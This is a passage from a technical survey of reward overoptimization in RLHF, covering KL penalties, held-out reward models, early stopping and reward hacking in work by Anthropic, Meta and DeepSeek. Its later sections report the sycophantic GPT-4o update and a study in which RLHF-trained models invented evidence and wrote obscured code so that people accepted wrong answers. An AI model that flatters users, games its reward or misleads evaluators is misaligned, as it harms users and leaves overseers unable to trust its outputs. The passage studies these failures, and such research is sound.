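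A rough calculation supports them. If proxy reward grows as c√KL, a run with KL coefficient λ converges at a KL of (c/2λ)² nats. If a policy gains 1 point of reward by 100 nats, c is 0.1, and with a λ of 0.001 the policy would reach 2,500 nats. Something else must have kept KL below 100, most likely the length of the runs, the learning rate and PPO's limit on each update.

### Reward and the square root of KL

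For much of training, reward rose roughly in a straight line with √KL. Bai and colleagues explain this by treating training as a small change to the reference policy. Let δ be the size of the change. The reference policy was not already optimized for reward, so reward can rise at once, by about aδ for some constant a. KL grows with the square of a small change, as bδ². Eliminating δ gives

reward gain ≈ (a/√b) · √KL.

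Policies of different sizes trained against the same reward model had roughly parallel lines when reward was plotted against √KL. A developer could therefore measure the slope with a small policy and use it to predict the reward of a large one. For example, suppose a small policy gains 0.2 reward for each unit of √KL. A large policy that starts with a reward of 1 should then reach about 2 at a KL of 25 nats. The researchers also guessed that the line might be an upper bound on reward, and Aouad and colleagues later proved a bound of this shape for an idealized model.

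The line is little help in deciding when to stop, because it describes proxy reward, which can keep rising after quality has peaked.

### A held-out reward model as a stopping signal

To detect overoptimization without new human ratings, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained the policy against one and used the other only to score its responses. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small ones eventually got poor scores from the 52-billion-parameter model.

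The researchers used the split to measure overoptimization, but a developer could also use it to decide when to stop training, by scoring each checkpoint with the held-out model and keeping the checkpoint with the highest score. The held-out score may still be rising when a gap appears between the two models' scores, so a gap alone is not a reason to stop. The researchers made the two models' scores comparable by first subtracting each model's average score on a common set of responses.

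In the following invented example, the two reward models share some errors, and the training model also has its own. The example omits the held-out model's own errors because training doesn't push the policy towards them.

| Training samples | True quality | Shared error | Training model's own error | Training score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
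| 150,000 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 250,000 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

True quality peaks at 150,000 samples and the held-out score at 200,000. Stopping at the held-out peak is 50,000 samples late, but it gives a quality of 1.1 instead of 0.8. If the shared error grew faster, the held-out score might never fall.

Anthropic's two reward models probably made many of the same errors. They learned from the same crowdworkers, who often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. If that preference was common enough to appear in both halves of the data, both models would reward invented links. The models also had the same earlier training and learned from responses by the same language models. In one test, the company's reward models strongly preferred a confident but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections to an admission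 of ignorance. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that such shared failures make their split test inconclusive.

A held-out model can therefore reveal errors caused by limited data, but not a mismatch between people's choices and what the developer wanted. That mismatch may have been large, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. A held-out model trained on different people's choices, and from a different language model, would be a better check. Holding back data is easier and does little harm to the reward model. According to the researchers' fit for helpfulness data, halving the number of comparisons lowers a reward model's accuracy by about one percentage point.

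### One stopping time for two goals

Some of Anthropic's earlier policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness. Responses to provocative prompts scored near the top of the comparison data's range, where the reward model had seen few examples, while responses to ordinary requests scored well within it.

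No single stopping time would have suited both goals, as was also true of Moskovitz and colleagues' two dialogue rewards. Anthropic partly solved this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, which changes the balance between the goals without changing λ or the length of the run.

The data collection had contributed to the problem. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful response when provoking the model, so the comparisons taught the reward model what to avoid but included few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. As a result, the assistant easily learned to refuse but had difficulty learning to give a better response.

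### Weekly retraining on fresh comparisons

Bai and colleagues believed that their reward models failed at high scores because few of the comparisons involved responses that good. So they repeated the whole process roughly every week for about five weeks. Crowdworkers compared responses from the best current policies, and the researchers added these comparisons to the old ones and used the combined data to train new reward models and policies. In each round, they trained a new policy instead of continuing to train the last one. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, they also showed crowdworkers responses from several checkpoints at once.

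The new comparisons were harder to predict. The final reward model was right on 74% of comparisons between the earliest models' responses, but on only 67% of those from the weekly rounds.

The researchers trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with the same settings, each on about 44,000 comparisons. One used only the earliest comparisons, and the other drew equally on comparisons from the earliest models, best-of-n sampling and the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, which is good evidence that newer data helped for reasons other than quantity. However, the test does not separate the effect of the weekly rounds from that of best-of-n sampling, and the researchers suspect that their crowdworkers also improved over the course of the project.

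Crowdworkers also compared checkpoints from throughout the final runs, which is half of the test that OpenAI's sweeps lacked. To complete it, Anthropic would have needed similar ratings for runs with a stronger penalty. The assistants became much more helpful during training, but by less than the reward model predicted. Part of this gap was unrelated to overoptimization, because the predictions came from single replies added to conversations that other models had written, while crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies. When the reward model scored those conversations instead, much of the gap disappeared. The rest could reflect the policies exploiting errors in the reward model.

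### The predicted gain from repeated rounds

Gao and colleagues used their gold-reward curve to predict how much repeated rounds should help. Suppose a policy moves a total distance d (the square root of KL) from the reference policy in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time. Each round covers d/k and adds

(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)),

where α and β are the constants of the curve. Adding up the k rounds gives

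R = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The first part is the gold reward from a single round of the same total length, and the second is the benefit of retraining. In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single round that ends at 20 nats has a gold reward of 1.79. Splitting it into two rounds adds 1.24, and splitting it into four adds 2.48.

The formula assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that distances add up. It can't hold for very short rounds, because the curve is infinitely steep at its starting point and each new round begins there. Under the formula, splitting training into enough rounds would therefore yield unlimited gold reward. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, but they didn't know how many.

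It also doesn't describe Anthropic's procedure, because distances don't add up when every round restarts from the original model. If α and β also stayed constant, extra rounds wouldn't improve such a policy. Any benefit has to come from a reward model that improves the curve itself.

### A synthetic test of four rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a synthetic gold reward. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. Each of the four rounds added comparisons on 1,000 prompts and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a λ of only 0.0001. They ran most designs with eight random seeds.

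Repeated rounds made overoptimization much milder when the policy restarted from the supervised model in every round. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once KL passed about 200 nats, but in the fourth round it stayed positive even at high KL. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Some of that advantage probably came from having more data, because the fourth reward model had four times as much as the first. But reward models trained on only the latest comparisons, or on a sample of the same size from all rounds, also did much better than the first-round model. So fresh data helped even when the amount stayed the same, as in Anthropic's controlled test.

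Starting each round from the previous policy worked worst. These policies overoptimized early and could not recover. Their average gold reward was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds, by which point their responses varied so little that PPO had few different ones to select from. Starting partway between the previous policy and that policy's own starting point gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most still did not recover.

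These results limit the use of the log k formula, which Wolf and colleagues did not fit to their data. For a fixed d, the formula predicts shrinking gains, with the second round adding 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. But it assumes that each round starts from the previous round's policy, and that design was the worst in the experiment.

Early stopping also matters more when a policy continues from round to round instead of restarting, because damage from a bad round carries over into the next. All of these runs lasted the full 6,000 steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether policies that continued would have done well if each round had stopped near its peak.

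### How Meta trained Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023) describes chat models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Meta collected 1.4 million human comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. As the data accumulated, Meta trained better versions of two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and five successive versions of the policy.

The first four versions did not use PPO. The 70-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and models of all four sizes were trained to imitate these picks. Choosing the best of 100 answers corresponds to only 3.6 nats of KL. At first, each version was trained only on answers from the version before it, and some skills got worse, such as writing rhyming poems, which the third version did less well than earlier ones. The researchers then included the best answers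 from all previous versions, which they say largely solved the problem.

PPO came last, starting from a model trained in this way. The KL coefficient λ was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. The reward was the safety score for risky prompts and for responses that looked unsafe, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Because the researchers rescaled this reward to a standard deviation of about one, λ is easier to interpret than in most papers. A KL of 100 nats would lower the reward by about one standard deviation for the smaller models and half of one for the larger models.

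If final KL is proportional to 1/λ², the larger models could have moved four times as far in KL as the smaller ones. But that relationship only holds for runs that converge, and Meta's may have ended before then. They lasted 200 to 400 iterations of 512 responses each, or roughly 100,000 to 205,000 responses, compared with 256,000 for InstructGPT. For the largest model, this took 18 to 37 hours.

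The researchers used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop each run. How well this protected against overoptimization depends on what scored the responses, which the description of the stopping rule doesn't specify. If it was the reward model used in training, the evaluations would show whether the policy had merely adapted to its training prompts, but not the reward model's own errors, which a held-out reward model might reveal. For example, a policy that has learned to write padded answers will also pad its answers to new prompts, and the same reward model will overrate them again.

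### Checking the reward scores against people

Meta's researchers knew that their reward models might stop tracking human preferences, and they checked for this in several ways. In one check, three annotators rated answers to a set of test prompts on a seven-point scale, and the reward models' scores were well calibrated with these ratings overall. A reward model could still badly overrate a few kinds of response, however, and a policy trained on its scores learns to produce those.

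The researchers also scored their models with a more general reward model they had trained on public comparison datasets. They had not yet seen its scores diverge from those of their own reward models, and suggested that the repeated updates might be why. This second model was more independent than Anthropic's held-out half because it learned from other people's choices. It was only partly independent, though, since Meta's own reward models were also trained on some public comparisons.

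With each new batch of annotations, annotators compared answers from the new version with answers from the previous one, so Meta could also notice a decline without a separate evaluation. This works like early stopping, but between versions instead of within a training run.

In a final evaluation, three people rated each comparison between the models and their competitors on about 4,000 prompts. The 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of comparisons with the version of ChatGPT then available, tied 31.5% and lost the rest. When ChatGPT answered without the system prompt Meta had given it, the 70-billion-parameter model's win rate rose to 44%. The prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks.

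Automatic judges favored Meta's latest model more than human raters did. It beat ChatGPT more than 60% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge, and its lead was even larger with Meta's own reward models. Among human raters, it won about 53% of comparisons, excluding ties. The prompts differed, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but a lead that is largest under the reward models and smallest among human raters is what one would expect if the policy had learned to exploit some of its reward models' errors.

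### Separating the safeguards

The two cases show that people can like an assistant trained without a strong KL penalty. Anthropic's penalty was too weak to have much effect, yet crowdworkers preferred the final assistant's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. A policy may still need restraint, because in these cases the runs were limited in length and the reward models were new.

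*Llama 2* offers less evidence about the penalty. It reports that the penalty was useful for stability and for reducing reward hacking, but includes no human ratings for different values of λ. The final models had also been through four rounds without PPO, so their human evaluations reveal little about the effect of the final PPO stage.

Fresh comparisons were the only safeguard in either project that had a controlled test with human judges. Meta could have run similar tests by training four versions of its last policy, one without the KL penalty, one without early stopping, one with an older reward model and one without the PPO stage, then asking people to compare each with the full recipe. Detecting a 55% preference takes about 780 comparisons, so the four tests would have needed about 3,100, just over 1% of the last weekly batch. The extra training runs would have been the main expense.

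Removing one safeguard at a time could still mislead a developer into concluding that neither is needed. Early stopping might end the run in time without the penalty, and the penalty might hold the policy near its peak without early stopping. A fourth run without either safeguard would therefore be essential.

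## DeepSeek-R1 and reasoning models trained without a KL penalty

Anthropic and Meta trained their assistants against reward models that had learned from human comparisons. Since 2025, many developers have also used rewards that a program computes by checking, for example, whether a mathematics answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests. They have often dropped the KL penalty when training with these rewards. DeepSeek used both kinds of reward for R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. It used the learned rewards only for a short final period because longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which the model exploits errors in the reward.

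### Four hundred steps of preference rewards

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek alternated between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The last stage of reinforcement learning took 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used rules to check answers to reasoning problems, such as mathematics and coding, throughout this stage. It added general requests, and reward models to score the responses, only for the final 400 steps.

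One reward model scored helpfulness and the other safety. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses compared by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. To guard against known flaws, DeepSeek had V3 judge each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. It also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses.

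These precautions did not prevent reward hacking. A longer technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes a plot in which the reward tends to rise during training while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, falls. The helpfulness reward model was trained only on questions that did not test reasoning, so it was not meant to measure programming ability. The policy may have learned to exploit the reward model, or training on general requests may have damaged an unrelated skill, as happened with InstructGPT. Human ratings of the general responses would help distinguish these explanations.

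DeepSeek's schedule amounts to early stopping for only the learned part of a composite reward. The model trains on the learned rewards for less time than on the rule-based ones, which a single stopping point for the whole run wouldn't allow. Moskovitz and colleagues achieved something similar by capping each reward. A cap still applies if the reward rises faster than expected, but a fixed number of steps may need to change with the learning rate or the reward model.

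The 400 steps that used learned rewards were similar in length to some earlier RLHF runs. If the batch size stayed at 512 responses, they covered about 205,000 responses, including those to reasoning problems. The longest Llama 2 runs covered about as many, and InstructGPT's covered somewhat more. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental model that used only rule-based rewards, for much longer, at 10,400 steps or about 5.3 million responses.

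Anthropic and Meta had dealt with the same problem by retraining their reward models on new comparisons. Guo and colleagues say they avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because retraining takes extra compute and adds complexity.

### A weak penalty with a moving reference

DeepSeek used a KL coefficient λ of 0.001 for R1-Zero and the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, and replaced the reference policy with the current policy every 400 steps. The final stage kept most of the same settings, so its coefficient was probably also 0.001. If DeepSeek kept the replacement schedule too, it replaced the reference policy at step 1,600, three-quarters of the way through the training on preference rewards.

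*DeepSeek-R1* explains that the reference is reset because a policy can move far from the original one over thousands of steps, and that updating it gives the policy room to explore while keeping training stable. R1-Zero's run contained 26 periods of 400 steps. If each period had converged, the run would have had the same optimum as a single period with a λ of about 0.00004. The penalty therefore limited how far the policy could move within each period much more than how far it moved overall.

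DeepSeek also had a reason to avoid the usual form of the penalty. PPO subtracts a penalty for each token from the reward, so a long response loses more than a short one. Suppose each token adds 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a correct answer gets a reward of 1, and a wrong answer gets 0. With a λ of 0.02, as in InstructGPT, a correct answer of 10,000 tokens loses 2 points and scores −1, while a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens scores −0.2. Training would therefore favor the short wrong answer. R1-Zero's responses could run to 65,536 tokens. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, avoids this pressure towards short answers by putting the penalty directly in the training loss instead of the reward.

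The limit on each update was also loose. In R1's first stage, the limit removed the incentive to raise a token's probability only once it reached 11 times its value when the policy wrote the response. DeepSeek found that a lower limit could discard the learning signal from many tokens, while a higher one could make training unstable. If the final stage used the same limit, the policy trained on learned rewards under two weak restraints, and the main protection against overoptimization was that this training was short.

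### Reasoning models without the penalty

*DAPO* (2025) presents a version of GRPO that has no KL term and trains only on questions to which the policy gives both right and wrong answers. GRPO scores each response by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, every score is zero. With a KL penalty, such a question would only pull the policy back towards the reference.

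According to *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), DAPO stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once they reach 28%, a much tighter limit than R1's. DAPO therefore keeps some restraint on the policy even without a KL penalty. *UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO in removing the KL term for training on very long outputs.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) reports similar success with ordinary PPO, simple rule-based rewards and no KL penalty. Its 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than DeepSeek's comparable model on two mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, after a tenth as many training steps. Both started from the same base model, but DeepSeek trained its model with a λ of 0.001 and the usual resets. The comparison shows that good results were possible without the penalty, but not that removing it caused the improvement, because the training algorithms also differed.

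In *Lecture 10* of his RLHF course, Lambert says that developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty to improve learning. He shows a run of about a million episodes in which a 7-billion-parameter model trained with no KL penalty (λ = 0). The reward rose throughout, while KL rose at first and then fluctuated. Lambert considers this pattern healthy, although in a run with a learned reward it could equally be a sign of overoptimization.

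### When a large divergence does little harm

Unlike a reward model, a rule that checks answers perfectly stays accurate on unfamiliar text. If the correct answer to a problem is 12, the rule accepts 12 however unusual the reasoning before it is, so the average reward equals the true success rate at any KL divergence from the reference model.

Correct answers may not require much divergence. If the reference policy solves a problem with probability p, a policy that gives only the reference's correct responses, in their original proportions, has a KL of ln(1/p) from the reference. R1-Zero began with an average success rate of 15.6% on AIME, a US high school mathematics competition. Perfect accuracy on a problem with that success rate requires a KL of 1.9 nats, and on a problem solved once in a thousand attempts it requires 6.9. Real runs diverge further from the reference because training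 also changes the length and style of responses, but if the rule that checks answers is perfect, these changes can't earn a reward for a wrong answer.

A small penalty also does little to restrain a reward of this kind. In the standard penalized objective, a reward of 1 makes a correct response exp(1/λ) times as likely relative to a wrong one. Even with a λ of 0.2, the optimum would raise a success rate of 15.6% to about 96%. R1-Zero reached 77.9% with a coefficient two hundred times smaller, so the training process limited it more than the penalty did. (GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the exact figures.)

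Large divergence can still harm qualities that the rule doesn't check. The weak KL penalty did not prevent R1-Zero from mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made the reasoning hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency gradually deteriorated without this reward and stayed stable with it, though the reward slightly reduced coding performance.

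A policy may also lose skills that the new training doesn't use. Lambert cites Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), who found that how much a model forgot closely followed its KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. They also found that reinforcement learning tends towards low-KL solutions even without a penalty, which may explain why developers can often omit it.

Another concern is that responses may become less varied. *The Choice of Divergence* proposes other divergences to keep them diverse. One option is to swap the two policies in the KL formula, so that the average is over the reference policy's responses. This strongly penalizes a policy that stops giving some of those responses, as the pretraining text in InstructGPT's training does.

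Rules can also contain mistakes. For programming problems without public tests, DeepSeek had a language model write candidate tests, then kept only those that correct programs passed and some incorrect programs failed. An incorrect program that passes all of these tests still earns full reward, and training will reinforce it. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training problems because their correctness is hard to determine.

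### Why the argument does not extend to learned rewards

Whether a policy learns to exploit its reward depends more on the source of the reward than on the subject of the tasks. In the 2026 experiment where an AI judge graded school mathematics, the policy gave almost no correct answers after unregularized training. If a rule had compared final answers instead, there would have been no judge to fool. Guo and colleagues write that a reward from a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on.

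Many general requests have no single right answer to check a response against. A researcher quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* says human reading preferences are an imperfect fit for reward-based training because they are subjective. More accurate labels would reduce a reward model's errors, but people could still disagree about which poem is best or which advice is most useful.

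Some researchers have trained against learned rewards without a KL penalty, but they needed another safeguard, and a poor safeguard can give worse results than none. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that a standard method designed for the worst plausible reward errors peaked at a gold reward of 0.79, compared with 1.20 for plain PPO.

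### Tool use and drift from the sampling policy

Lambert describes the same move away from KL penalties in training agents, which are models that use tools over many turns. GLM-5, released in 2026, was trained without the penalty so that it would improve faster. Moonshot AI's training recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use no KL penalty or reference policy. Lambert and his colleagues tested a KL penalty for TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out of the final recipe.

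The main concern in these systems is drift from the policy that wrote the training responses. An agent's task may run past 20 turns, and the policy being trained can change during that time. The software that generates text may also compute slightly different probabilities than the software that trains the model. In TMax, training was stable with fewer than 5 turns and became increasingly unstable beyond 10.

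PPO's usual limit handles this poorly because it is based on the ratio between a token's probabilities under two policies. If the probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio is 10, even though the probability changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Newer methods ignore tokens where the two policies differ too much, and one of them measures the difference in probability instead of the ratio. This keeps individual updates reliable, but it doesn't stop a policy from drifting steadily towards responses that a reward model scores too highly.

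The table brings together the disclosed settings.

| Model or recipe | Reward or task | KL coefficient | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Rules | 0.001 | Reference reset every 400 steps |
| DeepSeek-R1, first stage | Rules and language consistency | 0.001 | Reference reset every 400 steps, loose update limit |
| DeepSeek-R1, final stage | Rules, language consistency and learned rewards | Probably 0.001 | Learned rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps |
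| DAPO | Rules | None | Tighter update limit |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Rules | None | PPO's update limit |
| GLM-5 | Tool use | None | Ignores tokens that have drifted too far |
| Kimi K3 | Tool use | None | Ignores tokens that have drifted too far |

### Who judged the results

Most of the evidence for R1's final stage comes from benchmarks and model judges. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, and the score on Arena-Hard rose from 75.6 to 92.3. A version of GPT-4 judged both. DeepSeek had collected the training labels for its helpfulness reward model with Arena-Hard's prompt format, though with a different judge. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect preferences that model judges share but people may not.

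R1's Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029 over the same stage, so the decline in the reward-hacking plot did not cause a net loss in the released model. But these ratings compare the model before and after the whole stage. The last 400 steps, which used learned rewards, may have lowered the rating by less than the 1,300 steps without them raised it.

In January 2025, the released version of R1 tied for first place on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous responses, when the rankings were adjusted for style. This is good evidence that people liked the final model, but we can't tell from the votes how much they would have liked R1 after 200 steps of preference training, or after 800 steps with a stronger penalty.

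DeepSeek's choices are therefore better evidence about what developers find workable than about whether early stopping beats a KL penalty. To test that directly, researchers could restart training at step 1,300 with several values of λ, continue well past 400 steps, and have people compare the checkpoints. The test need not be expensive by industry standards. DeepSeek estimates that training R1 cost $82,000 in rented computing time, excluding R1-Zero and the creation of the fine-tuning data. If all steps cost about the same, repeating the last 400 with a new coefficient would cost less than $20,000.

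## Human approval as a stopping signal in the GPT-4o update and a controlled study

A developer needs a trusted measure of quality to choose a KL coefficient, a stopping time or a proxy point, and for general requests that measure is usually human approval. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, partly because users in a trial had liked it, and withdrew it within days because the model flattered people. In a controlled study from 2024, people accepted more of a model's answers after RLHF, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. Stopping training when approval drops can't help if approval keeps rising while quality falls.

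### The April 2025 update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew the model was misbehaving. Staff changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

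OpenAI uses the term "sycophancy" to describe how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This behavior raised concerns about mental health and emotional reliance on the model.

GPT-4o's training combined several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favor agreeable answers. Other changes included fresher data and better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy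 in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted a few days earlier, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

### Wrong weights in a composite reward

On this account, the update failed because of the weights in a composite reward. An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can cause such a failure together. Suppose the reference policy gives a candid answer and a flattering answer equally often, and the candid one's total reward is 0.4 higher. With a KL coefficient λ of 0.1, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward flatters the user 2% of the time. Now suppose two changes to the reward each shift the difference by 0.25 towards the flattering answer. After either change alone, the candid answer's reward is still 0.15 higher, and the policy flatters 18% of the time. After both, the flattering answer's reward is 0.1 higher, and the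 rate rises to 73%.

A stronger KL penalty would reduce the harm from this mistake but not correct it. With a λ of 0.5, the policy flatters 55% of the time under the bad reward, but also 31% under the original good one. Early stopping has the same limitation, because under ideal conditions it produces the same policies as a penalty. The remedy is to change the weights or cap the reward from user ratings at its proxy point. But to find that point, OpenAI would have needed a measure of quality that fell as flattery increased.

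OpenAI did not publish the KL coefficient, the final KL divergence or the rule for ending the run, so we can't conclude from this case that a KL penalty failed. It is also unclear whether quality rose before it fell, as it does in ordinary overoptimization. The new reward may have pushed the model towards flattery from the first step, in which case no stopping time would have been right.

### How the update passed its review

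Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed datasets, and an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The offline results generally looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy internally but had no release test for it. It gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it now calls wrong.

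The A/B test was not independent of the training. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a policy that had learned in training to earn thumbs-ups through flattery would also have done well in the test. The test also measured users' side-by-side preferences and how much they used the model, but flattery can raise these too. A held-out reward model has a similar weakness if it learned from the same crowdworkers as the reward model used in training.

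OpenAI recognized the problem after two days of monitoring early use, internal signals and user feedback. The feedback may have helped reveal it, but only after the update had reached everyone. OpenAI does not say which signal was decisive.

OpenAI then changed its release rules so that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a release, even when the evidence is a few testers' judgment and the A/B results are good. The company also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some releases, run an early trial with users who volunteer to give feedback. The new rules would probably have delayed the April update, but they rely on testers noticing what users miss.

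### Wrong answers that people accepted

OpenAI could not compare approval with true quality because most requests to ChatGPT have no answer key. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) made this comparison on two tasks with known answers.

In the first task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The passages came from QuALITY, a reading test, and averaged about 5,000 tokens. The evaluators were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They saw the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program for a problem from APPS, a set of programming challenges. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run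 it on their own tests.

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they based the reward on how evaluators tested programs. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators' verdicts.

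Evaluators judged the outputs of each model before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version they were seeing.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

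Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time after RLHF, which is worse than random guessing. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, so a few gullible people did not cause the increase.

The models had become better at defending wrong answers. On the reading task, they invented evidence that sounded relevant, picked misleading quotations from the passage, and stopped contradicting themselves. One argument included made-up statistics, which an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. On the programming task, incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of those in the dataset.

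### Whether the setup was realistic

Wen and colleagues describe their training as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute this after examining the code. For the reading task, the training software cut each passage to about 480 tokens, a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that more than 86% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the passage. The policy therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognize it, so training could only make the argument sound more convincing.

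Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. With the original code, the proxy reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the 2024 paper. They then switched to a newer model, gave it and the reward model the full passage, and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the proxy reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy learned so little, but the original decline must also have depended on the model or the prompts.

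According to the critics, Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because real evaluators also have limited information. They pointed to an earlier study whose judges had not seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other ways to check an argument, and that the 2024 paper does not mention the shortened passages.

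The critics' view that the training was not standard is more convincing, because a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a document would not hide most of the document from it. But the human results don't depend on this, because the evaluators had the full passage and still accepted far more wrong answers. The study therefore shows that people's approval can rise without any improvement in accuracy, but it does not show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

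The programming result is better supported, though the software also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment or any of the human evaluations. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on user ratings.

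### Why rising approval hides a peak

Let c be the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that evaluators accept, and f the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then

approval = c·t + (1 − c)·f.

Approval can rise because c rises or because f does. In the following invented run, evaluators always accept 80% of correct answers.

| Checkpoint | Correct answers | Wrong answers accepted | Approval |
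|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 55% | 45% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 52% | 55% | 68.0% |
| 4 | 45% | 70% | 74.5% |

Quality peaks at the second checkpoint, but approval rises throughout. Between the last two checkpoints, approval falls by 1.75 points because fewer answers are correct, but rises by 8.25 points because people accept wrong answers more often. A correct answer adds only t − f to approval compared with a wrong one, so approval depends less on correctness as f approaches t, and would not measure quality at all if people accepted right and wrong answers equally often.

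A developer who waited for approval to fall would never have stopped this run. Other uses of the same ratings fail similarly. If weaker KL penalties let the policy move further in this direction, choosing λ by approval would select the weakest penalty. A proxy point fitted to approval would be too high, or could not be found because approval would have no peak. A KL limit set in advance would still hold, but choosing it also requires a reliable measure of quality.

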